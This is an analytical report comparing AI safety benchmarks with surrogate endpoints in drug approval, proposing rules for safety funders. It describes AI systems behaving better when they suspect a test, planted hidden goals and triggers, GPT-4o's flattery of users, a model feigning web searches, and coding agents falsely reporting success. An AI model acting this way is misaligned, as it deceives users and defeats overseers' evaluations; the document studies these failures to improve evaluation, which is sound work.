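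Trying many methods against the same benchmarks tends to turn up some that suit those benchmarks in particular. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long adversarial conversations and looks for misconduct. They also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in each case.

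This is better evidence than most safety papers offer, and it suggests that the agents probably did more than teach the model the expected answers to particular questions. But the held-out benchmark and the simulated conversations are themselves surrogates, like a different marker measured in a cancer drug's confirmatory trial. If the tests share a flaw, it would go unnoticed. For example, a model that behaved well only in artificial conversations could pass all three checks.

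The researchers also narrowed their claim. They first presented the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures. The narrower wording fits the evidence because the method needs a benchmark to optimise, and the failures that worry people most may not have one.

### When a model recognises the test

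A shared flaw of this kind may already be affecting results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that training two models to reason about a written set of principles had cut covert misbehaviour about thirtyfold across 26 tests, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model. But the models' written reasoning often contained remarks that the situation looked like a test, and these became more common after the training.

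The researchers edited the model's reasoning to see whether suspecting a test affected its behavior. The model misbehaved more when they removed signs of this suspicion and less when they added them. They could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects it is being tested and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. The training leaves both rates unchanged and only makes the model suspect a test more often.

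| | Test runs in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use, if it never suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 per cent | 8.2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| After training | 90 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

The measured rate could fall by more than three quarters without any change for users. The study's actual result probably lies between that outcome and complete success, but the headline figure alone cannot show where. A researcher also needs to know how often the model registered a possible test before and after training, and how it behaved when it did not. The model's written reasoning can answer this only partly, because a model may register that it is being tested without writing it down.

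Models can often tell the difference between tests and real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked several models which were tests. The best model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Because the models were asked directly, the result doesn't show how often they make this distinction unprompted.

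### Models trained to misbehave

Serious misconduct is rare in ordinary models, so researchers often train a model to pursue a hidden goal, or to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and then check whether their tools can detect or remove the behaviour. These models are surrogates for models that develop such behaviour without anyone intending it. Their great advantage is that the researchers already know what the tools should find. DeepMind's team listed such models among the subjects it would turn to after autoencoders.

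In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that simple linear probes could predict almost perfectly when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave. They warned that planting the trigger might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered the hidden objective of a model that colleagues had trained. The fourth team had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

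The planted behaviour may be simpler than the natural kind. In one public competition on finding planted triggers, some successful methods searched for short, simple patterns, which worked because most of the triggers were short and simple. A tool can therefore score better on this surrogate for reasons unrelated to the failures people fear. The CAST investigators, by contrast, had plenty of natural deaths to count.

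To validate planted misbehaviour as a proxy, researchers would need a collection of models that had developed problems on their own. They could then test whether the tools that do best on planted cases also do best on natural ones. Even a handful of natural cases could show whether a tool fails outright. At present, safety researchers mostly assume that results on planted cases carry over to natural ones because the two are similar, much as the FDA relies on biological grounds when it judges a marker reasonably likely to predict benefit.

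### Before and after release

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a clinical endpoint is how a system behaves with real users. One of the clearest comparisons between a developer's checks and that behavior followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, then published an account of what its checks had missed.

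OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it rolled back because the model had become sycophantic, had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to these results. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

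Two surrogates failed here. The offline evaluations covered other kinds of behaviour, so good results on them were not evidence about flattery. The A/B test measured real users' approval, which was a poor surrogate for benefit because people tend to like being flattered. This limits what companies can learn by validating evaluations against A/B tests, whose outcomes may themselves need validating against a later result, such as whether users were better off a month afterwards.

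OpenAI researchers have since tried to make the test more like real use. In December 2025 they described a method that takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the failures. Models recognised these replayed conversations as tests much less often than they recognised purpose-built ones. Using this method, the researchers also found a previously unknown fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched.

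Because the replayed conversations come from users of the product, a developer can estimate how often a failure will occur and compare the estimate with the rate after release. Doing this for many releases would produce the record that a trial-level test requires. The method would work best for frequent failures, because one that happens once in ten million conversations will seldom appear in a replayed sample. Old conversations also don't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

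### Benchmarks without a check

Outside these cases, little evidence connects safety benchmarks with harm. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They combined each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single number, then correlated that number with safety benchmark scores across many models. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks, so a developer could report progress on safety merely by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on a few benchmarks, including tests of hazardous knowledge.

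A benchmark that tracks general ability may still predict harm, since a more capable model might really be more truthful. But a rise in the score is evidence for a safety method only if general ability stayed about the same, so it matters that Chen and colleagues held capability roughly constant.

A broader survey appeared in January 2026. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

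| What the benchmark does | Number of benchmarks | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for risks already known and defined | 170 | 81 per cent |
| Scores mainly by pass or fail | 166 | 79 per cent |
| Uses single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68 per cent |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38 per cent |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34 per cent |

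Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their cutoffs. Pass-or-fail scoring can give the same mark to a model that gives a rude answer and one that explains how to make a poison.

Yu and colleagues call this problem a proxy of a proxy. A researcher first turns an idea such as "harmlessness" into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a score. Both steps can go wrong, and few researchers check either against real-world outcomes. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm users experience.

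Converting a benchmark score into an expected number of failures requires knowing at least how often users make the kind of request the benchmark contains. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2 per cent of the harmful requests in a benchmark. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful on the first service and 1 in 10,000 on the second, the first will fail 20 times per million requests and the second twice. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation using estimates of real use, and find that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

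They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This is sensible for the failure rate among harmful requests, since real users may be more inventive than the people who wrote the benchmark, but it would be wrong for the rate among all requests, since most are harmless.

Even a careful benchmark can leave untested whether its scores correspond to real outcomes. The review by Yu and colleagues examines AIR 2024, which takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Those sources support its choice of categories, and the close agreement between its automated judge and human graders supports its grading. However, a language model wrote most of the prompts, each test is a single exchange, and the refusal rate has no margin of error. Yu and colleagues cite MEDFAIR, a benchmark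 of fairness in medical imaging, as an attempt to calibrate scores against real outcomes. It ties its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

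## Where does the comparison with drug approval break down?

The comparison is weakest in two places. Medical researchers can eventually count deaths, but the failure that AI safety researchers fear most may happen once or never. Also, unlike a tumour, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The other differences are mostly matters of degree, and one of them partly favours AI research.

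### What people have borrowed from drug regulation

Most comparisons of the two fields focus on how the regulator works, not on surrogates. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter wrote a history of drug testing for Microsoft, which dates it to January 2025. They describe a system in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and can veto a product based on the results. A company earns nothing from a drug until a regulator authorises it, and in their account the need for authorisation underpins a worldwide system of trials.

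The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, is more interested in the information that the FDA extracts. The drug industry was once about as opaque as the AI industry is now, but drug companies must now hand over large amounts of internal documentation, and the FDA publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies'. The institute also wants AI companies to demonstrate benefits, because nobody can weigh harms against unmeasured benefits. It objects, however, that the FDA relies on industry fees, that staff move between the agency and the companies, and that regulatory hurdles reduce competition.

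*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on cars and aircraft as well as drugs. They argue that evaluators should measure things that track real-world risks, keep revising the measures, and build institutions to do the work. Their example of revision is car safety, where early efforts concentrated on drivers' errors, later ones focused on how well the car protected its occupants, and European rules then added protection for pedestrians and cyclists.

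Few people have borrowed the idea of a surrogate itself. Raman and colleagues used it, along with the phases of clinical trials, to design their staged evaluation of medical language models. The Surrogate Science Project describes three practices in AI as surrogacy problems: using language models instead of people as judges, testing safety methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and treating a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation. The project argues that surrogacy depends on causation, not correlation, which is also the lesson of CAST. So far it offers AI researchers more a way to frame the problem than results, since its featured software is about drug development and biomarker funding.

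The AI Now Institute notes that FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on an endpoint for each drug, so each trial tests a definite question, while makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test. Weidinger and colleagues add that developers design these systems to be open-ended, and that the same input can produce different outputs.

This is a strong objection to approving a whole chatbot the way the FDA approves a drug. It is a weaker objection to judging a safety method that way, because a researcher can make a claim as narrow as a drug's approved use, such as that the method reduces how often one chatbot helps users make weapons. A researcher who claims only that a method makes models "safer" has not yet specified an endpoint.

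### An outcome that may happen only once

Doctors learned that encainide and flecainide increased deaths because investigators could compare 56 deaths among patients taking the drugs with 22 among those taking a placebo. If safety researchers fear a single catastrophe, they will never be able to make such a comparison.

AI safety researchers can count smaller failures, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains what those counts establish. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The paper compares current practice with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, medicine kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims based on them.

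A test set of 520 prompts, as in one of the paper's examples, shows why test set size matters. The figures below assume the prompts are independent and typical of what users send.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that all 520 come out clean | Clean prompts needed to rule out that rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 per cent | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 per cent | 30,000 |
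| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95 per cent | 3,000,000 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a common harm and almost no evidence against a rare one.

Reports from real use can reveal harms that are too rare for a test to detect. Weidinger and colleagues cite the US database of adverse events after vaccination, which helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes caused inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Such reports can also improve the earlier tests. For example, if monitoring shows that users misunderstand a model's working code, evaluators can start testing whether the code is easy to read.

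Another nearer outcome is harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model beyond what conventional tools already allow (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use either a model or only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Independent auditors could also look for failures that nobody has reported.

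Incidents, uplift and audit findings can all serve as intermediate endpoints, but they are weaker evidence than deaths in a trial. Each is a surrogate for catastrophe, and nobody can test how well it predicts catastrophe without observing several catastrophes. Suppose researchers found that a method's effect on a benchmark predicted its effect on incidents with an R² of 0.6. If the relationships are linear, and the benchmark carries information about catastrophe only through incidents, its R² for catastrophe is 0.6 multiplied by the unknown R² between incidents and catastrophe, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

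The correlation between a method's effect on ordinary mistakes and its effect on serious harm could well be near 0. A method might prevent thousands of careless mistakes and do nothing about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause serious harm. In the cholesterol treatment trials that Gordon pooled, deaths from heart disease fell while deaths from other causes rose, and researchers knew this only because they had counted both.

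Drug regulators also sometimes have to decide without observing the final outcome, as the FDA does when it relies on animal studies of anthrax vaccines. Models trained to misbehave play a similar role in AI safety research. The FDA's example shows that a regulator can act responsibly on such evidence when it has no alternative, but we can't infer from it how often such decisions turn out to be right.

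### Few safety methods, and models that soon change

Validating bone density as a surrogate endpoint took 52 randomised trials. AI safety researchers have far fewer methods whose effects have been measured in real use, and developers may replace the models within months. Schmidt Sciences' funding programme *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is based on the observation that methods for reducing unsafe behaviour do not carry over reliably between model families, settings or levels of ability.

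This directly threatens the trial-level method. Schultzberg says the strongest assumption in his paper is that past changes and the next one come from the same population. He also notes that the relationship between scores and outcomes would not stay constant if quality reached a ceiling, because further gains on the evaluation would then do little for users.

Medical markers also transfer poorly between diseases. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival in colorectal cancer but not in breast cancer. However, colorectal cancer will still be much the same disease when researchers finish validating the marker, whereas AI systems may have changed a lot by the time a milestone is validated.

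Still, AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can copy a model exactly, apply a safety method to one copy, and give both copies the same prompts. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time, which is why an unmeasured difference between patients can produce the surrogate paradox. Experiments on models are also fairly cheap. Weidinger and colleagues describe the cost of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, as a warning about rising expense, but running it once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processor time. A trial that counts fractures typically costs more than $500 million.

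Researchers could test dozens of methods on copies of one model and compare each method's effect on a benchmark with its effect on a harder test. But they lack outcomes from real use, because they cannot copy the users.

Researchers could also treat the change from one model to the next as extra uncertainty. The worked example for cancer drugs used a slope of 0.5 and a prediction error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. With the same figures, a safety method would have to cut failures on the benchmark by about 32 per cent before anyone could predict fewer failures in real use. If changing models added an independent error of 0.2, the combined error would be √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and the required cut would rise to about 58 per cent. Only methods with large effects could pass. To estimate the extra error, researchers would also need outcome data from several generations of models.

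### Subjects that can recognise a test

A disease does not change in response to the marker investigators choose, but AI safety researchers adjust their methods until the benchmark score improves, and the result may suit the benchmark without making the model safer.

The main difference is that AI researchers can make far more attempts to get a favourable result. Drug companies look for favourable results too. CAST's designers admitted only patients whose heartbeats had responded to treatment, and Oncopeptides declared success after reclassifying 29 patients in its control group. But if a company runs three trials of useless drugs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 14 per cent. A researcher who tests 100 useless variants on a benchmark, with the same 5 per cent chance each, is almost certain to get at least one. Medicine's usual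 defences, such as naming the endpoint in advance and dividing the 5 per cent between several tests, would also work for AI research, but researchers would have to apply them far more strictly.

Training an AI model against a metric changes the model in whatever way raises the metric, and some models can also distinguish tests from real use. Bacteria and HIV can evolve resistance to a drug, but they are responding to the drug, not to the laboratory test.

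The nearest medical equivalent is a patient who guesses from the side effects that he is taking the real drug and reports less pain as a result. Investigators protect against this with placebos and by preferring endpoints that a patient's beliefs cannot change, such as death. Safety researchers have no such endpoint when their only evidence is the model's behaviour in tests.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Comparing a trained copy with an untrained one doesn't solve this, because the training may make one copy more likely than the other to recognise the test. Adding more test prompts doesn't help either, because the error is systematic.

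Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on a forum for safety research, disputes the view that this is always better. Some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and the choice of which to hold back affects how well developers can later check whether the model has the aims they intended. Sponsors of cancer trials keep survival data blinded for a related reason. But holding back a measure mainly prevents developers from tuning the model to it. Unlike a disease, a model may recognise a test that it has never been trained on, so the two still differ in kind.

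### A veto and a grant

A drug company runs an expensive trial because the FDA can keep its product off the market without one. A funder of safety research can only refuse to pay. Losing that money matters a great deal to a small academic group and very little to a company that earns its income from selling AI products. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a personal blog post, finds that the two industries look similar in early research and diverge on the way to market.

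According to the AI Now Institute, doctors, insurers and whistleblowers also provide a check on drugs when the FDA has not been rigorous enough. Doctors have a professional duty to their patients, and Medicare refused to pay for amyloid antibodies outside studies that would collect more evidence. The institute finds few equivalents in AI, where smaller companies mostly depend on the large cloud providers and are in no position to check them.

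The FDA's veto is weaker in practice than it appears. Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed, and doctors could still prescribe bevacizumab for breast cancer after the FDA withdrew its approval for that use. A funder's decision not to renew a grant can take effect much sooner. But the FDA's power matters most before approval, when a company must produce evidence or forgo the revenue, and a funder has no comparable power over a large AI developer.

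Governments could create an approval regime for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of the most advanced AI models, but lists seven recommendations that governments would need to carry out first. Such a regime would judge models, not research methods, so it would not directly settle whether a safety benchmark deserved credit. But companies would have a reason to find out, because they would need evidence that the regulator accepted. Benamouzig and Carpenter describe the same incentive in drug development. Without that incentive, someone has to pay for validation voluntarily, as a few companies did for bone density.

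### Who pays for a mistake

A patient who takes a useless drug may suffer its side effects or miss a better treatment, whereas a useless safety method that earns a research team another grant wastes money and time. If this waste were the only harm, funders could reasonably accept much weaker evidence than the FDA does.

Misleading surrogates waste research money in medicine too. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that cutting the time to market by a year raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent, and warns that poorly validated surrogates divert resources to ineffective therapies. A funder who rewards a poor benchmark similarly encourages other teams to work on it.

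The larger risk is that a good score on a safety test could give a developer false assurance and lead it to release a system it would otherwise have held back. This mistake is easy to make if the score mostly tracks general ability, as *Safetywashing* found many safety scores do. Open Philanthropy, which funds safety research, worries that evaluations of dangerous abilities are too immature for the role people expect them to play. It wants tests that can establish a serious risk as well as rule one out.

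False assurance can also harm people who never chose to take the risk. A patient offered a drug with accelerated approval can read on the label that its benefit is unproven and decide whether to take it. The AI Now Institute observes that employers, police forces and banks often use AI on people with less power, who may not know about it and have little way to object.

The right standard therefore depends on what someone will do with the result. As with early drug approval, the minimum chance of success is C / (B + C), where B is now the benefit of backing a method that works and C is the harm of backing one that doesn't. If a funder is deciding on a small follow-up grant and C is a quarter of B, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough. If a developer would use the same score to justify releasing a dangerous system and C is four times B, the required chance is 80 per cent.

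## Which rules could a safety research programme adopt?

Eight rules could help a safety programme produce evidence strong enough to inform a decision about whether to release a dangerous system. They are inferences from medicine's experience with surrogate endpoints, not an existing code, and each has drawbacks.

### Before anyone gives credit

A funder could grade each benchmark it accepts as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, and publish the grade along with the methods and models it covers. The scope matters because a surrogate that works in one cancer can fail in another. On the evidence so far, probably no safety benchmark would count as validated.

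Funders would also have to revise the grades. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, drug companies treat the FDA's table of surrogates as a list of accepted markers, regardless of the evidence for each one. The federation wants expert committees to re-examine the table every year and the FDA to be able to drop markers with no clear link to patients' outcomes. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) adds that the FDA demands the most evidence for new markers and rarely audits old ones. A safety funder should grade popular benchmarks as strictly as new ones.

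A wrong grade could misdirect research, because researchers follow the measures that funders accept. The institute cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment than solid tumours. In that study, 92 per cent of blood cancer approvals relied on short-term surrogates, compared with 53 per cent of solid tumour approvals.

The funder and the team should agree on a confirmatory test before the team gets credit for its benchmark score. They would specify who uses the system, what the investigators count, how many cases they need, and which result would mean failure. The FDA could dismiss the reanalysis of the Pepaxto trial because the company had devised it after seeing the data. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including representatives of drug companies, insurers and patient groups, about what predicts success after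 accelerated approval. Interviewees saw three bad signs: a poorly designed confirmatory trial, a small effect on the surrogate, and use of the pathway as a "salvage option" for a drug that had fallen short of full approval. These are opinions, but they suggest that a team should get no credit for a proxy it turned to after a better test had failed.

The drawback of requiring teams to register tests in advance is that they can't register a test for something they haven't discovered yet. Exploratory research would still deserve funding, but a team should not use it to claim that a system is safer.

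The test should also be under way before the team announces its benchmark result. Enrolment in drug trials falls once patients can get the drug elsewhere. A safety test could lose its control group in the same way, because a company that has heard a method works will be reluctant to run some of its systems without it. This rule delays announcements and means paying for tests of some methods that turn out to be useless. Small teams often can't afford to start a test, so the funder would usually have to pay.

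### What counts as confirmation

The label of a drug with accelerated approval must describe any doubt about the drug's expected benefit. A safety team could do the same wherever it announces a result, including in abstracts, press releases and the documents that a developer publishes with a model. One sentence would be enough: "This method lowered the score on one benchmark, and nobody has yet tested whether it prevents harm in use." This rule would take the least effort of the eight. Its main weakness is that readers may ignore the sentence.

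A confirmatory test in AI safety should measure something closer to the harm than the original benchmark did, such as failures in real use. A better score on a second benchmark should not count as confirmation. The FDA has accepted similarly weak evidence for many cancer drugs, converting them to regular approval based on another surrogate, without evidence that patients live longer.

For the rarest harms, there may be no measure closer to the harm itself. The FDA's draft guidance rules out accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial is not feasible, but a safety funder that copied this rule would have to refuse credit to much of the work on catastrophic risk. It would be better to let such methods stay at "reasonably likely" indefinitely and state clearly that no available test can confirm or refute that rating.

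The test should measure harm as well as benefit, because torcetrapib improved both kinds of cholesterol but more patients taking it died. A safety method can make a model refuse legitimate requests, make it less capable, or teach it to misbehave only when it does not suspect a test. Checking for these effects requires a larger test, especially when the harms are small, so the team should say in advance how large a harm the test can rule out.

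### Expiry dates and shared costs

Credit for a milestone should expire on a date fixed at the start unless the result has been confirmed. The drug Ocaliva kept its accelerated approval after its trial had failed. An expiry date reverses that default by requiring the team to act to keep its credit. If the credit expires, the funder would stop listing the method as promising and stop paying for work that assumes it is effective, though other people may still remember the original announcement.

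Some good methods would lose credit because their tests missed the deadline, as drug trials sometimes do for understandable reasons. Allowing one extension, with published reasons, seems a fair compromise, since a deadline that can be extended indefinitely has little effect.

The eighth rule is that funders should pay jointly to validate benchmarks, since a validated benchmark helps every team, including those that paid nothing. The bone density study had to rely on donated data and its leaders' spare time. The Institute for Progress knows of only one government programme that does this kind of work, run by ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research. The programme is trying to produce the evidence needed to qualify new measures for trials of ageing treatments. One measure is intrinsic capacity, a score that combines movement, cognition, psychological health, vitality and the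 senses.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that several US health agencies commission the analyses that link markers to outcomes. Safety funders could similarly require every team to deposit its benchmark results and later test results in a shared format. This would divert some money from new methods, and academics usually gain more career credit for novel work than for checking.

### An invented programme

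The following programme and its numbers are invented. A team wants to stop coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software, from claiming to have fixed faults when they haven't, so it trains them to report honestly on their work. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, many of them impossible, the original agent falsely claims success on 200 and the trained agent on 80.

The funder grades the benchmark as reasonably likely to predict false reports in real use, but only for training methods applied to coding agents from one family of models. The programme then follows a fixed schedule.

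| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team and the funder register the confirmatory test |
| 6 | Companies that have agreed to take part start sending real tasks to the two agents at random |
| 8 | The team announces the benchmark result and says that the method is unconfirmed |
| 18 | The test result is due |
| 24 | The credit lapses if there is no result |

Engineers check 2,000 finished tasks from the original agent and 2,000 from the trained agent, without knowing which agent did the work. The team expects the original agent to make a false report on 4 per cent of real tasks. To detect a fall to 2.4 per cent, it needs about 1,900 tasks from each agent (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level). It also has to show that the trained agent's completion rate is at most 5 percentage points lower than the original's. At half an hour per task, checking all 4,000 takes 2,000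 hours, which is more than one person's working year.

Two possible results show how the rules would work.

| | Original agent | Trained agent, pass | Trained agent, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports in 2,000 tasks | 80 | 44 | 74 |
| Fall in percentage points (95 per cent interval) | | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) |
| Tasks completed | 71 per cent | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |

If the method passes the test, it gets full credit for this family of models. The drop in completed tasks is 1 point, and the interval rules out a drop of more than about 4 points. False reports fall by 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on the benchmark. The funder adds both percentages to the shared record as one data point for validating the benchmark.

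If the test fails, the interval rules out the 1.6-point fall that the test was designed to detect. The provisional credit ends, and the funder publishes the result beside the original announcement. An improvement on a different benchmark would not restore the credit, but the team can propose a new test, with the method starting again as unconfirmed. The failure also goes into the shared record. One failure isn't enough to lower the benchmark's grade, because the fault may lie with the method, but several would be a reason to do so.

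This example is easy because false reports are fairly common and an engineer can check them. If they occurred once in 100,000 tasks, the same test would probably find none in either group.

### When is it worth running the test?

The team in the example might prefer never to finish its test, because it already has credit for the benchmark result and would lose that credit if the test failed. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists notes that drug companies may have little incentive to run studies that could show a marker does not predict patients' outcomes.

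Suppose the team gains b if the test confirms its method and loses w if the test refutes it. The test costs c, and never running it costs k. If the chance of success is p, running the test brings the team pb − (1 − p)w − c on average, and not running it brings −k. A team that cares only about these amounts therefore runs the test only if

pb + k > c + (1 − p)w

With p = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and w = 2, the left side is 0.5 + k and the right side is 2, so k must exceed 1.5.

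That is less than the loss from an honest failure, which is 3 including the cost of the test. But a team usually knows more about its method than the funder does, and teams that expect to fail are the most tempted to stay silent. To get a team that is certain of failure to run its test, the funder has to make sure silence is penalised more heavily than an honest failure, so k must exceed 3.

It can also make the test cheaper or a failure less damaging. The table shows how large k must be when b = 1.

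| Chance of success | Team pays for the test (c = 1, w = 2) | Funder pays (c = 0, w = 2) | Funder pays and failure costs half as much (c = 0, w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 0.75 | No penalty needed | No penalty needed |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 0.5 | Anything above 0 |
| 25 per cent | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 per cent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An expiry date raises k, the penalty for silence, without a fine, because a silent team then loses the same credit as a refuted one. Suppose that 1.5 of the loss of 2 from refutation is lost credit and the other 0.5 is embarrassment. With an expiry date, k is 1.5, so a team with an even chance of success is indifferent about running a test at its own expense. If the funder pays for the test, any team with a better than one-in-six chance of success will run it. Without an expiry date or any other penalty for silence, the chance would have to be above two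 in three even if the funder paid.

A funder can make it easier for teams to report failures honestly by paying to test their methods and publishing negative results without blame. Refuted methods should still lose their credit, since teams would otherwise have less reason to avoid weak ones.

### What safety funders do now

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), described a plan to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part. Applicants had to propose a quantitative metric for each of four technical objectives, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and forecast how each metric would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. This allowance is useful because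 many safety scores rise simply as models become more capable. ARIA also planned for separate teams to develop benchmarks in applications such as energy and transport, which it could use to judge the machine-learning work.

These are good milestones, but the call's technical questions don't ask applicants to name a later test of whether the metrics predict safety in use. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody, and it stopped the selection before making the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected and that he thought many of the capabilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. The decision was closer to a company dropping a drug because a rival is about to reach the market than to a withdrawal after a failed trial.

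*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for checking AI-written software and other systems by mathematical proof. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" before the programme ends in late 2027. She expects other people to build the most important applications afterwards, and says how to encourage this is still an open question. The plan does not name a later test of whether those applications make AI safer.

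Proofs need such a test too, because a proof only shows that a system meets its specification in a mathematical model, and the model may not match the world. Ammann describes an earlier example from DARPA, whose HACMS programme built software components with proofs of correctness. The components held up when teams of attackers repeatedly tried to break into real systems that used them, including a helicopter with a crew. That is close to a confirmatory test, because the attackers were not limited to the failures the designers had thought of. DARPA's standard questions for proposers also cover mid-term and final exams, but not what should happen after a failed exam or who will check the result years later.

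The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems and funds research, leads the Alignment Project with a group of public, private and charitable funders. The project's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The table compares the Alignment Project's terms with those in ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024). The Alignment Project's terms come from AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and the standard agreement of DSIT, the government department that funds AISI. Other funders in the group may use different agreements.

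| | ARIA's standard grant | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Every quarter, against agreed outputs | Monthly under DSIT's agreement, with payment in arrears after milestone reports |
| If the work goes badly | ARIA may cut the grant, redefine the outputs, require remedies or end the grant | If a team can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund |
| At the end | An independent accountant or auditor certifies how the team used the money | AISI checks the team's final report against the agreed outcomes |
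| Afterwards | ARIA may ask about the impact of the results | DSIT's agreement has an annex for performance measures and long-term outcomes |

Both funders can stop paying much faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug. DSIT's agreement shortens the notice for ending a grant without fault from three months to 30 working days. But these powers mainly concern whether a team does the work it promised. An Alignment Project deliverable can be a research paper, code, a simulation, an experiment, a service or a prototype, so a team could complete its project in full even if its method later proves useless.

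Neither ARIA's clauses on review and reporting nor AISI's guidance for applicants requires a team to name a later test, start it before announcing a result, or give up credit if the method fails. ARIA comes closest to asking for later proof, because after a grant ends it can request information about the results' impact and benefit to the UK. The team normally has a month to reply, but it does not have to run a test. ARIA can also redefine outputs during a grant. This suits exploratory research, but it would defeat the purpose of a confirmatory test if ARIA did it after seeing the data.

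Another difficulty is that evidence from real use will often arrive after a grant's last payment. AISI recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and that other Alignment Project grants last six to 24 months. After the last payment, the funder has little left to withhold, so k in the incentive condition is close to zero unless the team wants another grant. A funder could hold back a final instalment until the team reports its confirmatory test, and pay it whether the method passed or failed.

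Some of the procedures these rules would need already exist. DSIT could name the confirmatory test in its annex on long-term outcomes, and ARIA could collect the result through its right to ask questions later. At AISI, the researcher who helps an applicant improve a proposal does not sit on the panel that makes the final assessment. AISI could apply the same separation when it judges whether a method has passed.

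AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants, which could be used to try some of these rules. Setting aside 5 per cent of a round the size of the first would provide about £1.35 million for shared validation, somewhat less than the $2 million or so that the bone density study cost. The bone researchers could reuse data from decades of trials that had already counted fractures, whereas safety researchers would have to pay to collect most of their outcome data.
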